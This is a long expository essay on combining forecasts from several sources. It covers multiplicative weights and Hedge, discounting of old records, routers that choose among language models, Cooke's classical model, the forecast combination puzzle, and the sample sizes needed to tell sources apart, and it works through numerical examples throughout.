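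When her weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so halving the weights on that side removes at least a quarter of the total. If she has *K* sources, the total after *M* wrong votes is at most *K* × (3/4)^*M*. But a source that made only *m* mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be smaller than that. Together, these bounds give *M* ≤ 2.41 × (*m* + log₂ *K*).

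This limits her mistakes, but not by enough. With three sources, the best of which is wrong 20 times in 100, the limit is 52 mistakes, but she could expect only 50 by tossing a coin. She will usually do much better than the limit.

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's algorithm, Hedge, improves on this by working with any loss between 0 and 1 and updating more gently. After each outcome, the analyst multiplies each source's weight by exp(−*η* × loss), where *η* (eta) is a learning rate she chooses. She then divides the weights by their total so that they sum to 1. She can either pick one source at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, or take the weighted average of the sources' forecasts.

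Suppose three sources start with equal weights and build up total losses of 1, 2 and 3. With *η* = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.607, 0.368 and 0.223, which become weights of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 after rounding. The order in which the losses arrived makes no difference. The learning rate makes a great deal of difference:

| Learning rate *η* | Loss of 1 | Loss of 2 | Loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
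| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At a rate of zero, the weights would stay equal forever. At a very high rate, she would simply follow whichever source was ahead.

For the late container in the analyst's first week, her colleague, the tool and the language model had squared losses of 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25. With *η* = 0.5, their weights go from one third each to 0.29, 0.34 and 0.38. If they gave the same three forecasts again, the weighted average would be 68% instead of 70%, a change that seems about right for one result.

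### Why regret grows slowly

Regret is the analyst's total loss minus the total loss of the best single source in hindsight. For Hedge, it grows at most in proportion to √(*T* ln *K*), where *T* is the number of outcomes. The bound is again proved by tracking the total weight, this time without rescaling it to 1.

1. All *K* weights start at 1, so the total starts at *K*.
2. If the best source has a total loss of *L*, it ends with a weight of exp(−*ηL*). The final total is at least that large.
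3. In a round where the weighted average loss of the sources is *a*, the total gets multiplied by at most exp(−*ηa* + *η*²/2). This follows from the fact that e^(−*x*) is never more than 1 − *x* + *x*²/2 when *x* is positive.
4. If the average losses add up to *A* over all *T* rounds, the final total is at most *K* × exp(−*ηA* + *η*²*T*/2). Comparing this with step 2 and taking logarithms gives *A* − *L* ≤ (ln *K*)/*η* + *ηT*/2.

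*A* is her expected total loss if she picks sources at random. If she averages their forecasts and uses squared loss, her loss is no higher than *A*.

The first term is large when *η* is small, because she takes a long time to leave bad sources, and the second is large when *η* is large, because she overreacts to individual results. Their sum is smallest when *η* = √(2 ln *K* / *T*), and regret is then at most √(2*T* ln *K*).

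With three sources, the limit on regret is about 15 after 100 outcomes and 47 after 1,000. The limit per outcome falls from 0.15 to 0.047, and it keeps falling towards zero. Going from 3 to 100 sources only about doubles the limit after 1,000 outcomes, from 47 to 96.

She can do much better with squared loss. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) credits Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth with showing that Hedge, if it averages forecasts and is suitably tuned, keeps regret within a limit proportional to ln *K*, however many outcomes there are. The limit is (ln *K*)/*η*, and a learning rate *η* of 0.5 is low enough for it to hold. For three sources, that makes the limit 2.2, roughly what she would lose by answering 50% on nine containers.

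The analyst's regret can be close to zero even if all her sources are bad. If all three forecast worse than someone who says 50% every time, she will learn to forecast about as badly as the best of them. To guard against this, she can add a fourth "source" that always gives the base rate, say 80% if that is how many containers usually clear on time. The guarantee then covers this source too, and the limit only rises from 2.2 to 2.8. If most of the weight ends up on the base rate, her real sources aren't adding much.

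The guarantee also applies to the forecasts that sources submit, which may differ from what they believe. Freeman and colleagues show that a forecaster can sometimes gain influence under multiplicative weights by misreporting, even when the loss is proper.

### Sources that change

The analyst can scale down an old record by hand when a vendor announces a change, but not when the vendor quietly replaces the model behind a tool. Suppose a tool has been right on 90 of 100 containers when its model is quietly replaced, and the new version gets 5 of the next 10 right. If the analyst counts all 110 results equally, the estimate of the tool's accuracy is still 86%.

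Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by multiplying all earlier counts by a factor *r* between 0 and 1 each time a new result arrives, so a result from *n* steps ago counts as *r*^*n*. With *r* = 0.9 and the hits and misses spread evenly, the estimate for the replaced tool drops to about 62%.

The remembered results never add up to more than 1 / (1 − *r*), which is 10 when *r* is 0.9, so the analyst can never be more certain about the tool than she would be after ten results counted in full. Even if it is right a thousand times in a row, her estimate can't rise above 11/12, or 92%, and its log-odds weight can't rise above 2.40. Forgetting old results lets her react quickly when a source changes, but it also limits how certain she can become about a source that stays the same.

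*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a much shorter memory. After five successes in a row, the ordinary Beta estimate is 86%, and the discounted estimate with *r* = 0.5 is about 75%. After one failure, the ordinary estimate falls to 75% and the discounted one to just under 50%. That drop might be sensible for a source that switches between good and bad periods, but for a steady source it is an overreaction to one miss.

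ElSalamouny and colleagues calculate the error of the discounted estimate for sources that switch at random between hidden states, each with its own chance of success. One example has four states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. If the source usually changes state at every step, discounting makes the estimates worse, because the last few results reveal little about the next state. If it almost never changes state, discounting discards useful data. Discounting helps between these extremes, when a state lasts long enough to be worth learning but eventually changes.

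One suggestion is to set the factor to *r* = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of results over which the source stays the same, but it came without a method for estimating *m*. The analyst could try several factors on her old records and keep the one whose estimates, made before each outcome, had the lowest squared loss.

Hedge has the same problem, but worse. If tool A has made 20 fewer mistakes than tool B and *η* is 0.5, B's weight is about 0.00005. Even if A then gets everything wrong and B gets everything right, B needs 20 more results to match A's weight.

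Mark Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share update prevents weights from getting this small. After each ordinary update, the analyst takes a small fraction *α* of every weight and divides the total equally among the *K* sources. A source with weight *w* ends up with (1 − *α*)*w* + *α*/*K*.

With *α* = 0.05 and the same two tools, B's weight settles at about 0.06 while A is right and B is wrong every time. When they swap roles, B overtakes A after five results. The drawback is that about 6% of the weight stays on a bad tool for as long as A is better. That is a small waste if the tools' reliability never changes, and I expect most people who depend on software from outside vendors would find the tradeoff worthwhile.

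### Weights by subject

All of these rules give each source one number, which can mislead when a source is good at some things and bad at others. Suppose a tool's forecasts were right for 76 of 80 containers of machinery and 12 of 20 containers of food. Its overall accuracy is 88%, for a log-odds weight of 1.99. The analyst's colleague is right 80% of the time on both, for a weight of 1.39, so the tool's forecast outweighs his on both kinds of cargo. But on food the tool is right only 60% of the time and its weight should be 0.41, so the analyst ought to follow her colleague there.

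Keeping separate records fixes this but leaves fewer results in each. She has only twenty results for food containers, and if she also splits the records by port and season, some categories will soon have one result or none. A good compromise is to use the tool's overall record as the prior for each subject. If she counts the overall 88% as ten cases, her estimate for food is (8.8 + 12) / (10 + 20), or 69%. That gives a weight of 0.82, still well below her colleague's. As more food containers arrive, the overall record matters less.

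Splitting by subject also requires her to choose the subjects, and she may choose badly. She could instead learn from the results which features of a question matter. Developers do this when they build routers, which are programs that select which of several language models should answer a query.

### Learning which model to ask

Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, designed a router for the common case where users rarely say whether an answer was good. They motivate it with a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers of several models. Among six of these models, the best won on 31.9% of prompts and the worst on 7.3%, so no model was the right choice for most prompts.

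The router turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each model, it keeps a matching list of learned coefficients. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products to predict that model's rating on the prompt. In the simplest version, it sends the prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating. A model's weight therefore depends on the prompt.

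Ratings from people or from a stronger model cost money, so the router can get only *m* ratings for *T* prompts, with *m* much smaller than *T*. About every *T*/*m* prompts, it looks back over all the unrated prompts so far and requests a rating for the one that would reduce its uncertainty most. This tends to be a prompt unlike those already rated. Without looking back, the router could use all its ratings on one kind of prompt and get no information about the others.

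Wei and colleagues prove that if each request brings ratings for every model's answer, regret is at most proportional to *dT*/√*m*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the length of the list that represents a prompt. Four times as many ratings would halve this limit. If only the chosen model's answer is rated, the limit is √*K* times larger, or about 2.4 times for six models. Regret here is measured against the best model for each prompt, a much tougher standard than the best single source, which is used for Hedge. But the proof assumes that ratings follow the multiply-and-add formula, apart from random noise.

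In the experiments, the router learned to choose well among models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA and Mistral, which are now several generations old. The ratings are also a weaker result than a container's arrival, because they are another model's judgments. GPT-4 both gave the ratings and was one of the models rated, so a router trained on them could learn GPT-4's preferences along with the models' abilities.

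Broader comparisons suggest that routing gains are real but small. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models on 21 datasets. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, didn't reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| How the model is chosen | Average score |
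|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best learned router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A model that got the query right, whenever there was one | 91.64 |

If we treat each dataset as a subject, using the best model for each subject scores about five points higher than using the best single model for everything. The best router already gains almost four of those points. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between queries on the same subject, where a model's record on that subject doesn't help.

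Simple methods do well at turning results into weights. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) cites work arguing that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router performs as well as the best learned routers. A nearest-neighbour router finds the past queries most similar to the new one and uses the model that did best on them, so it relies on each model's track record on a very narrow subject.

The top score of 91.64 is probably higher than better routing could achieve. With 33 models answering, one of them will sometimes be right by luck, and a router can't predict which one from past results.

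## Do learned weights beat equal weights?

An analyst who gives every source the same weight needs no records and won't overrate a source because of one lucky week. Learned weights are worth the effort only if they produce more accurate results. They should, in theory, if she knows how good each source is. But she has only estimates, and errors in them can reduce accuracy by more than the weighting improves it.

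In tests on panels of experts who estimate unknown quantities, performance weights have usually beaten equal weights, but in economic forecasting the simple average has been surprisingly hard to beat.

### Cooke's classical model

Some decisions depend on quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how much the ice sheets will add to future sea levels. Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the late 1980s to combine experts' estimates of such quantities. Because the outcome may be decades away, the experts also answer calibration questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. In one example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had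 tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

An expert answers each question with three numbers. She gives the truth a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one (her median), and a 5% chance of being above the highest. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how the organiser turns these answers into weights.

1. She counts how often the truth fell into each of the four intervals that the three numbers create. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares *p* are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
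2. She measures the gap between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares as 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *M* is the number of questions.
3. She calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. This p-value is the expert's statistical accuracy, and higher is better.
4. She gives the expert an information score, which is higher when the expert concentrates her probability in a small part of the plausible range. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answer 40, 50, 60 scores 1.14 and the answer 30, 50, 70 scores 0.55.
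5. She multiplies statistical accuracy by information. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold get a weight of zero, and the others get weights in proportion to their products.

The organiser then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. She can score this combination as if it were another expert, so she tries every threshold and keeps the one whose combination scores best. The threshold also makes the score proper in the long run.

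Statistical accuracy falls very steeply as more of an expert's ranges miss the true value. The table shows this for ten questions, with the misses split evenly above and below the range.

| Truth outside the expert's 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |

Suppose one expert misses two questions and has an information score of 0.55. Another misses six, but her ranges are half as wide and her information score is 1.14. Multiplying statistical accuracy by information gives about 0.46 for the first expert and 0.002 for the second, so the first gets more than 99% of the weight. Information only matters much between experts with similar statistical accuracy. Low accuracy is common, and about three-quarters of the 530 experts in the data Cooke and colleagues analysed would fail a calibration test at the 5% level.

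Small differences in the calibration score mean little, though. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who scores 0.83 on ten questions. A second expert gives the same answers, except that four of her medians are exactly right, and she scores only 0.39 because the method counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane suggest using the score to separate clearly poor calibration, below about 0.05, from the rest.

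### Results on new questions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times information) in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison was in-sample, meaning that the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them, and the organiser had picked the threshold to maximise that score.

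A fairer test needs outcomes that played no part in setting the weights. The quantities that the panels met to estimate rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke held back some of the calibration questions instead. They set weights from 80% of a study's questions, scored the combination on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. On this out-of-sample index, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in a thousand.

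The share of questions used to set the weights affects the result somewhat. The third column shows the performance-weighted score divided by the equally weighted score, averaged across studies using the geometric mean.

| Share of questions used to set weights | Studies won by performance weights | Average score ratio | Chance of that many wins if there were no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 | 0.243 |
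| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 1.53 | 0.002 |

Out of sample, the advantage of performance weights is smaller than the in-sample ratio of 3.36, and it comes from narrower distributions rather than better calibration. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in 42, even though their average statistical accuracy was lower (0.43 against 0.54). In the original 33 studies, their information score was about twice that of equal weights when at least half the questions were used to set the weights, which corresponds roughly to 90% ranges half as long.

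That may be a good trade. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so 0.43 isn't alarming, and someone building a sea wall would much rather plan for a narrow range than a wide one. But in a study with ten calibration questions, the 80% split leaves only two for the test, too few to reveal much overconfidence. Colson and Cooke reply that the short test affects both methods equally. This is not fully convincing, because overconfidence is the fault a short test is most likely to miss, and the method with narrower ranges is more at risk of it. With the 50% split, which has a longer test, the advantage remains but is weaker.

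For someone who only wants a single best guess, averaging the experts' whole distributions helps more than weighting the experts by performance. On the salmonella question, the experts' medians averaged 533, while the true number was 200. Averaging their distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200, with either equal or performance weights. Over 570 such forecasts, the average of medians had errors 1.46 times as large as the median of the equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times as large as the median of the performance-weighted ones. Performance weights therefore reduced the errors by a further factor of only about 1.13. Even that probably overstates their benefit, since the weights came from the same questions used to measure the errors.

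Averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their distributions is a common mistake, and it can produce a range that none of them considers likely. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6. A fair comparison therefore has to use equal weights on whole distributions, as Colson and Cooke did.

### Clemen's criticism and the replies

Robert Clemen was the first to ask, in 2008, whether Cooke's weights would perform well out of sample. He left out one question at a time, set the weights from the rest, and tested the weighted combination on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If each method were equally likely to win each study, a result at least that good would occur about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later used the same approach in two analyses, and found a significant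 advantage for performance weights across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke repeat his example, in which one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, and the equally weighted forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert earns four times the second's weight on the other nine tosses, so the weighted forecast becomes 68% heads and gives the omitted tail only 32%. Leaving out a head shifts the forecast toward tails by the same amount, so the performance weights predict the omitted toss worse than equal weights do in either case.

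But the example depends on the sample being exactly balanced. Averaged over all the sequences a fair coin could produce, leaving out one toss at a time correctly estimates how weights learned from nine tosses perform on a tenth. Cooke's statistical accuracy isn't an average over single questions, so the worry may still apply to it, but the coin example doesn't show that it does.

A better reply is to hold back more questions. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 questions each, split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues then ran every possible split for 62 studies, and performance weights won in 45. Colson and Cooke combined these studies with their own 33, removed overlaps and counted 54 wins in 73 studies. The count would be more persuasive if more of it came from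 outsiders. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, who favour performance weights themselves, acknowledge in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that mainly advocates of the model have proposed and used these validation methods.

They also describe an objection by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. An expert may do badly on ten questions because she was tired or because the questions happened not to suit her. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts in a panel, which created invented experts whose answers came from a mix of real ones. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones.

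Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 shuffled versions of each of the 49 panels. If only luck were at work, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have exceeded the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in two or three panels. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone might explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at the calibration questions. It doesn't show whether the same experts are better at the questions the panel met to answer, whose outcomes nobody has seen. Cooke and colleagues also go too far in treating it as refuting equal weights. Equal weights may do better than estimated ones even when experts differ in skill, if there is too little data to show by how much.

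The weights can be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and weights were calculated from 13 of the questions at a time, in 560 different splits. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split. For seven of them, the weight swung between 0 and 1 depending on which 13 questions were used. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not the particular weights a panel ends up with.

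Performance weights also lose badly to equal weights in some panels. In a study labelled San Diego, they scored less than half as well as equal weights on the 80% splits, although they had done better in-sample. The number of experts or questions did little to predict such failures. Whether the panel included at least one very well-calibrated expert mattered most.

### The forecast combination puzzle

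Economists met the same problem when combining forecasts of single numbers, such as next year's growth. In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger derived the weights that minimize the error variance of two combined forecasts. These weights depend on the size of each forecast's errors and the correlation between them. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the fifty years of research that followed, in which increasingly sophisticated weights often failed to beat the simple average.

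James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after forecasting output growth in seven developed countries. The simple average was among their best methods, and it has continued to do well. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data, and the median of four basic models came sixth for single-number forecasts. These are impressive results for methods that learn no weights, though other entries beat them.

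The usual explanation is estimation error. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis considered two forecasts for which equal weights are the best possible. An analyst who estimates the weights from past errors will get something like 0.43 or 0.58 instead of 0.5, and do slightly worse than if she had used equal weights. If equal weights are only close to the best, she faces the same estimation error and has little to gain.

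### A case with two forecasts

Suppose the analyst has two forecasts of how many days late a container will be. Neither runs high or low on average. Their errors have variances of 1 and 1.5, and a correlation of 0.5. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, give the formula for the best weight on the first forecast:

(σ₂² − *c*) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2*c*)

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the error variances, and *c* is the covariance of the errors, which is 0.5 × √1.5 = 0.612. The best weight is therefore (1.5 − 0.612) / (2.5 − 1.225), or about 0.70.

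With that weight, the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.882, compared with 0.931 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecast alone. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the forecasts, and using the best weights instead of equal ones reduces the variance by only another 0.049.

If she uses another weight *w*, the variance is 0.882 + 1.275 × (*w* − 0.696)². The added variance grows with the square of her error in the weight. If she gets the weights backwards and puts 0.30 on the better forecast, the variance rises to 1.078. That is 0.147 higher than with equal weights, an increase three times as large as the reduction the right weights would have given her.

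An estimated weight with a standard error of *s* adds 1.275 × *s*² to the variance on average. This is less than the 0.049 that equal weights add only if *s* is below about 0.196, the distance between the best weight and 0.5. So her estimate beats equal weights only if it is typically closer to the best weight than 0.5 is.

The standard error after *n* past rounds is about 0.83/√*n*, so she needs roughly 18 rounds to break even. This assumes that the errors are independent from one round to the next and follow a normal distribution that never changes, which is rarely true of real forecasts.

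The number of rounds she needs depends heavily on how much the forecasts differ in variance. If the variances were 1 and 1.1, the best weight on the better forecast would be 0.55, and she would need about 330 rounds. If they were 1 and 4, the best weight on the worse forecast would be zero, and a few rounds would be enough to justify moving away from equal weights.

More sources make the problem harder because she has more weights to estimate. With ten forecasts there are nine free weights, and estimating them adds about nine times as much variance as estimating one. If the best weights still had a variance of 0.882, only 0.049 below that of equal weights, she would need about 160 rounds to break even.

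### Other causes of the puzzle

Estimation error explains why the gains are small, but researchers may also miss real gains. Frazier and colleagues simulated two forecasts whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, then applied a standard test of whether the estimated weights beat equal ones. With fewer than 1,000 observations, half for fitting and half for testing, the test detected the advantage less than half the time. So the lack of a significant difference in a study of a few dozen quarters is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

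They trace the problem to the usual habit of fitting each forecasting model first and the weights afterwards. They propose fitting the models and the weights together, so that each model is fitted to improve the combination. In an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, this removed the puzzle. The method only works for models that can be refitted, though, so it doesn't help the analyst decide how much weight to give her colleague.

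In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) point out that the forecasts in published comparisons have usually passed some screening already. Economists drop models that fit badly, and professional forecasters don't publish forecasts they think look foolish. The remaining forecasts are of similar quality, which is when equal weights work best. Publication bias may also make equal weights look better than they are, since researchers have little reason to report that the simple average did badly.

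The simple average is much less safe when nobody has screened the sources. Qian and colleagues consider two forecasts, one based on the correct model and one that always gives the historical mean. The simple average of the two predicts only half of each movement that the good forecast correctly predicts. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the unpredictable part, the average's error variance is 25% higher than the good forecast's, however much data the forecasters have.

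The analyst should look for the best source in that example, but for the best mixture in the two-forecast example above. Qian and colleagues argue that many comparisons confuse these aims, even though the best mixture is much harder to learn. With *K* sources and *T* rounds, trying to match the best single source adds error proportional to (ln *K*)/*T*. Trying to match the best mixture adds error proportional to *K* ln(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T* when *T* is large. Ignoring constants, the added error for three sources and 100 rounds is about ten times as large for the mixture.

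Changes in the sources or in the world also favour equal weights. A forecast that did well before a financial crisis may do badly during one, and weights learned in the calm period then favour the wrong forecasts. Qian and colleagues cite a study of professional forecasts in which some complicated weights looked promising until the researchers included the crisis years.

### Weighting climate models

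Climate scientists have moved away from equal weights, which they call "model democracy". *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, a June 2026 preprint by Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, describes wide agreement that weights should reflect both performance and independence. Models can be tested against the climate observed so far, but not yet against the climate of 2100. As with Cooke's panels, the weights are useful only if skill on questions with known answers carries over to the others.

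Independence matters because climate models may share components, and therefore errors, so near copies can count twice. ClimWIP, a popular method, addresses this by combining a performance weight with an independence weight, which depends on how similar a model's output is to the others'. But models can also agree because they are right, and it's impossible to tell from output alone whether they agree for that reason or because they share components.

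Grusdt and colleagues prefer to score the weighted average as a whole, looking for sets of weights that make the average of all the models fit the observations well. In simple constructed examples, this method accounts for shared errors without a separate independence weight, much as the covariance does in the two-forecast formula. But it tends to understate the uncertainty.

The results also depend strongly on the prior, which is what the researchers assume about the weights before seeing any data. Treating every possible set of weights as equally likely can strongly favour something close to equal weights, perhaps without the researcher noticing, because the assumption sounds neutral. With 38 artificial models, nearly all such sets gave a weighted average very close to the plain mean, because with so many models the high and low weights mostly cancel out. Grusdt and colleagues recommend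 a prior that puts more probability on uneven weights, so that the averages can cover much more of the models' range.

### Between equal and learned weights

The analyst can also combine the two methods by estimating the weights and then moving them part of the way back towards equal, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the two-forecast case, suppose she always moves them halfway, so that an estimate of 0.80 becomes 0.65. The table gives the approximate error variance she should expect under the same ideal conditions.

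| Past rounds | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.931 | 1.059 | 0.939 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.905 |
| 50 | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.931 | 0.891 | 0.897 |

Weights set halfway between equal weights and the full estimate beat equal weights after about 6 rounds, compared with 18 for the full estimate, and they beat the full estimate until about round 54. Moving only halfway cuts the loss from estimation error to a quarter but keeps three-quarters of the possible gain. Someone with a short record of the sources' results should stay closer to equal weights, and can move away from them as results accumulate.

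How far to move from equal weights also depends on the sources. Three established forecasting services that use similar data probably deserve nearly equal weights, even after a year of results. In a pool of unvetted tools, however, one may be useless, and a simple average would give it as much weight as the others. Dropping the clearly bad sources and averaging the rest solves this problem without precise estimates.

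A forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community gives some support to this cruder approach. From the third year on, Hanea and colleagues grouped the previous year's best forecasters together and averaged their forecasts with equal weights. In the year they report in detail, this group had a better Brier score than the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They observed the same pattern in the other years with such a group. Adding Cooke's weights within the group improved its score only slightly, and that improvement was in-sample and also not significant.

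If the analyst can't tell which situation she is in, she can use past results to decide how much weight to give the simple average. Qian and colleagues propose treating it as one more candidate forecast, alongside the individual sources and more complex combinations. In Hedge, she can do this by adding the average of her three sources as a fourth source, just as she could add the base rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, her total squared loss can then exceed that of equal weights by at most 2.8, however many containers she forecasts.

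## How many results are enough, and which are missing?

That guarantee limits how much the analyst can lose by learning her weights, but it doesn't show which source is better. To find that out, she usually needs more results than people expect, and they have to be a fair sample of the cases she cares about.

### Telling two sources apart

Suppose one source is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and each forecasts a separate set of containers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed to detect such a gap. With the usual settings, it is

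*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is the gap and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two scores on one case. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *d*. For right-or-wrong answers, a source with accuracy *p* contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to *V*. For 70% against 60%, *V* is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, and *n* is about 350 containers for each source. For 65% against 60%, *n* is about 1,470, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

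At ten containers a week, split between the two sources, the first comparison would take about sixteen months and the second more than five years.

She doesn't have to wait that long before acting. After 50 results each, the 70% source will be ahead about 83% of the time and tied about 5%. If she loses nothing by switching, that is reason enough to lean towards whichever source is ahead.

After 50 results, she can't trust the size of the gap. With so few cases, a difference has to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction will make the true ten-point gap look almost twice its size or larger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on this kind of exaggeration in language-model research.

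### Asking both sources the same questions

The comparison gets cheaper if both sources forecast the same containers. Suppose the results for 100 shared containers are:

| | Second source right | Second source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First source right | 53 | 17 |
| First source wrong | 7 | 23 |

The first source is right on 70 containers and the second on 60, as before. Both were right or both were wrong on 76 of the containers, so the whole difference comes from the other 24. The first source alone was right on 17 of those and the second alone on 7. McNemar's test checks whether luck could easily produce a split that uneven. With sources like these, *V* falls from 0.45 to 0.23, and about 180 shared containers distinguish the sources as well as 350 separate containers for each would.

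The variance falls because both sources tend to err on the same containers. If their errors were independent, she would need 350 shared containers. That is still half as many as she would need if she tested each source on separate containers.

Shared questions help with probability forecasts too. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that part of the expected squared loss depends only on the question. That part is the same for everyone in a forecasting tournament, so it cancels out when we subtract one contestant's score from another's. Over many questions, we can tell from these differences who is more accurate, even though nobody ever learns the true probabilities.

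With a language model, the analyst can also reduce noise by asking the same question several times in fresh conversations and averaging the scores. She can't do this with her colleague, because he would remember his first answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest gap that can be established between two models is about 11 points when comparing their overall scores, 8 when comparing them problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 when also averaging over repeated answers. However, repetition can't make up for having only 164 problems.

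Related questions are a more common problem. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may miss several questions. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent, so the test was only as informative as about a thousand independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A standard error half its true size makes 100 cases look as informative as 400.

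### The best of many

Luck becomes a bigger problem when the analyst picks the best record from a large group. A source that guesses on ten yes-or-no questions gets nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Among 20 such sources, the chance that at least one scores that well is 19%, and among 100 it is 66%. A 90% record is therefore weaker evidence of skill if she picked the source for its record than if she had chosen it in advance.

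The problem remains even when one tool is better than the rest. Suppose one tool is right 80% of the time, fifty others are right 70% of the time, and all of them answer 20 questions with independent errors. The best tool finishes alone in first place only about 7% of the time. It is more likely than any other single tool to score very high, but at least one of the fifty others usually gets lucky enough to tie or beat it.

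Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of about 100 questions, scored so that the more accurate of any two forecasters would probably do better. When the contestants ranged up to very accurate forecasters, the winner was often not one of the most accurate. In other settings, the winner was still less likely to be among the few best than most people would guess.

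Rankings also involve many comparisons at once. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The analyst would do better to treat those neighbours as tied.

### Shrinkage and regression to the mean

A good correction for luck is to pull each record towards the average of the group. The estimate for a source is

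group average + *B* × (its hit rate − group average)

where *B* is the variance of the sources' true accuracies divided by that variance plus the variance due to luck. For a hit rate over *n* cases, luck contributes about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. This is shrinkage again, applied here to estimates of accuracy instead of to weights.

Suppose a group of tools averages 70% accuracy, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01). After ten results each, luck adds 0.021 to the variance of their scores, so *B* is 0.01/0.031, or 0.32. A tool that got nine out of ten right has an estimated accuracy of 76%. After 100 results each, *B* is 0.83, and a tool that got 90% right has an estimated accuracy of 87%.

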